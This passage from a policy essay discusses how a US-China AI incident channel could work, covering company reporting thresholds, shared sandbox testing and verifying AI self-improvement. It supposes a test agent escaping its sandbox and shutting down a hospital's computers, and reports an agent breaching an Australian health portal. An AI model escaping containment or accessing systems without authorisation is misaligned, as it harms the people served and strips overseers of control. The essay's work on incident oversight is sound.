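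The objection is largely correct for a limit on computing power or a ban on autonomous military operations. It is weaker for the incident line and the joint guardrails, the measures the two governments have announced, because officials would depend on companies to tell them what had happened and how dangerous it was.

If an agent that Z.ai was testing got out of its sandbox and shut down an American hospital's computers, U.S. officials would see an attack from China and have to decide quickly whether somebody had ordered it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University has warned that one country could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. At first, only Z.ai's engineers would know what the agent was supposed to do, how many copies were running and whether they had stopped them all.

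Somebody at Z.ai must first decide that the incident is serious enough to report. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would need to require major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought unauthorised access by an autonomous agent was a likely threshold. The Hugging Face incident and the breach of an Australian government health portal, which Australia attributed to an OpenAI agent, would both have met it.

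Officials could write the thresholds themselves, but Asia Society finds that neither government has an institution with both the technical skill to evaluate frontier models and the authority to act on the results. Under an executive order of June 2026, American security agencies also use a classified benchmark to decide which models need special attention, and American negotiators may be unable to show it to their Chinese counterparts. Both sides could discuss a threshold that a company had published. Published Chinese thresholds would also give Beijing its own text to bring to the talks, which might answer Cai's objection to rules defined by America.

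Negotiators also need test results. If the two countries exchange only testing methods, as Bessent described, neither will learn whether the other applies them well. As a simple check, American and Chinese testers could run the same sandbox test on the same open-weight GLM model and compare their scores, without either side revealing a secret. If the scores differed widely, the testers would need to fix the method before relying on each other's results. Z.ai could help by supplying its own results for the model.

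Finally, the people running the line need to know whom to call. The incident commander and government contacts that Z.ai reports having could already serve as much of the Chinese end. The contacts' names can stay private, and detailed test results could go to regulators in confidence. But the thresholds need to be public, because officials and legislators in the other country can't be reassured by a rule they have never seen.

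Information from companies matters most for agreements on AI self-improvement. The Institute for Progress recommends that Washington use its dialogue with China to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. An inspector who counts chips may see that a data centre is busy but not that a model there is training its successor. To write a rule for such training, negotiators would need companies such as Alibaba to explain how their self-improvement runs work.
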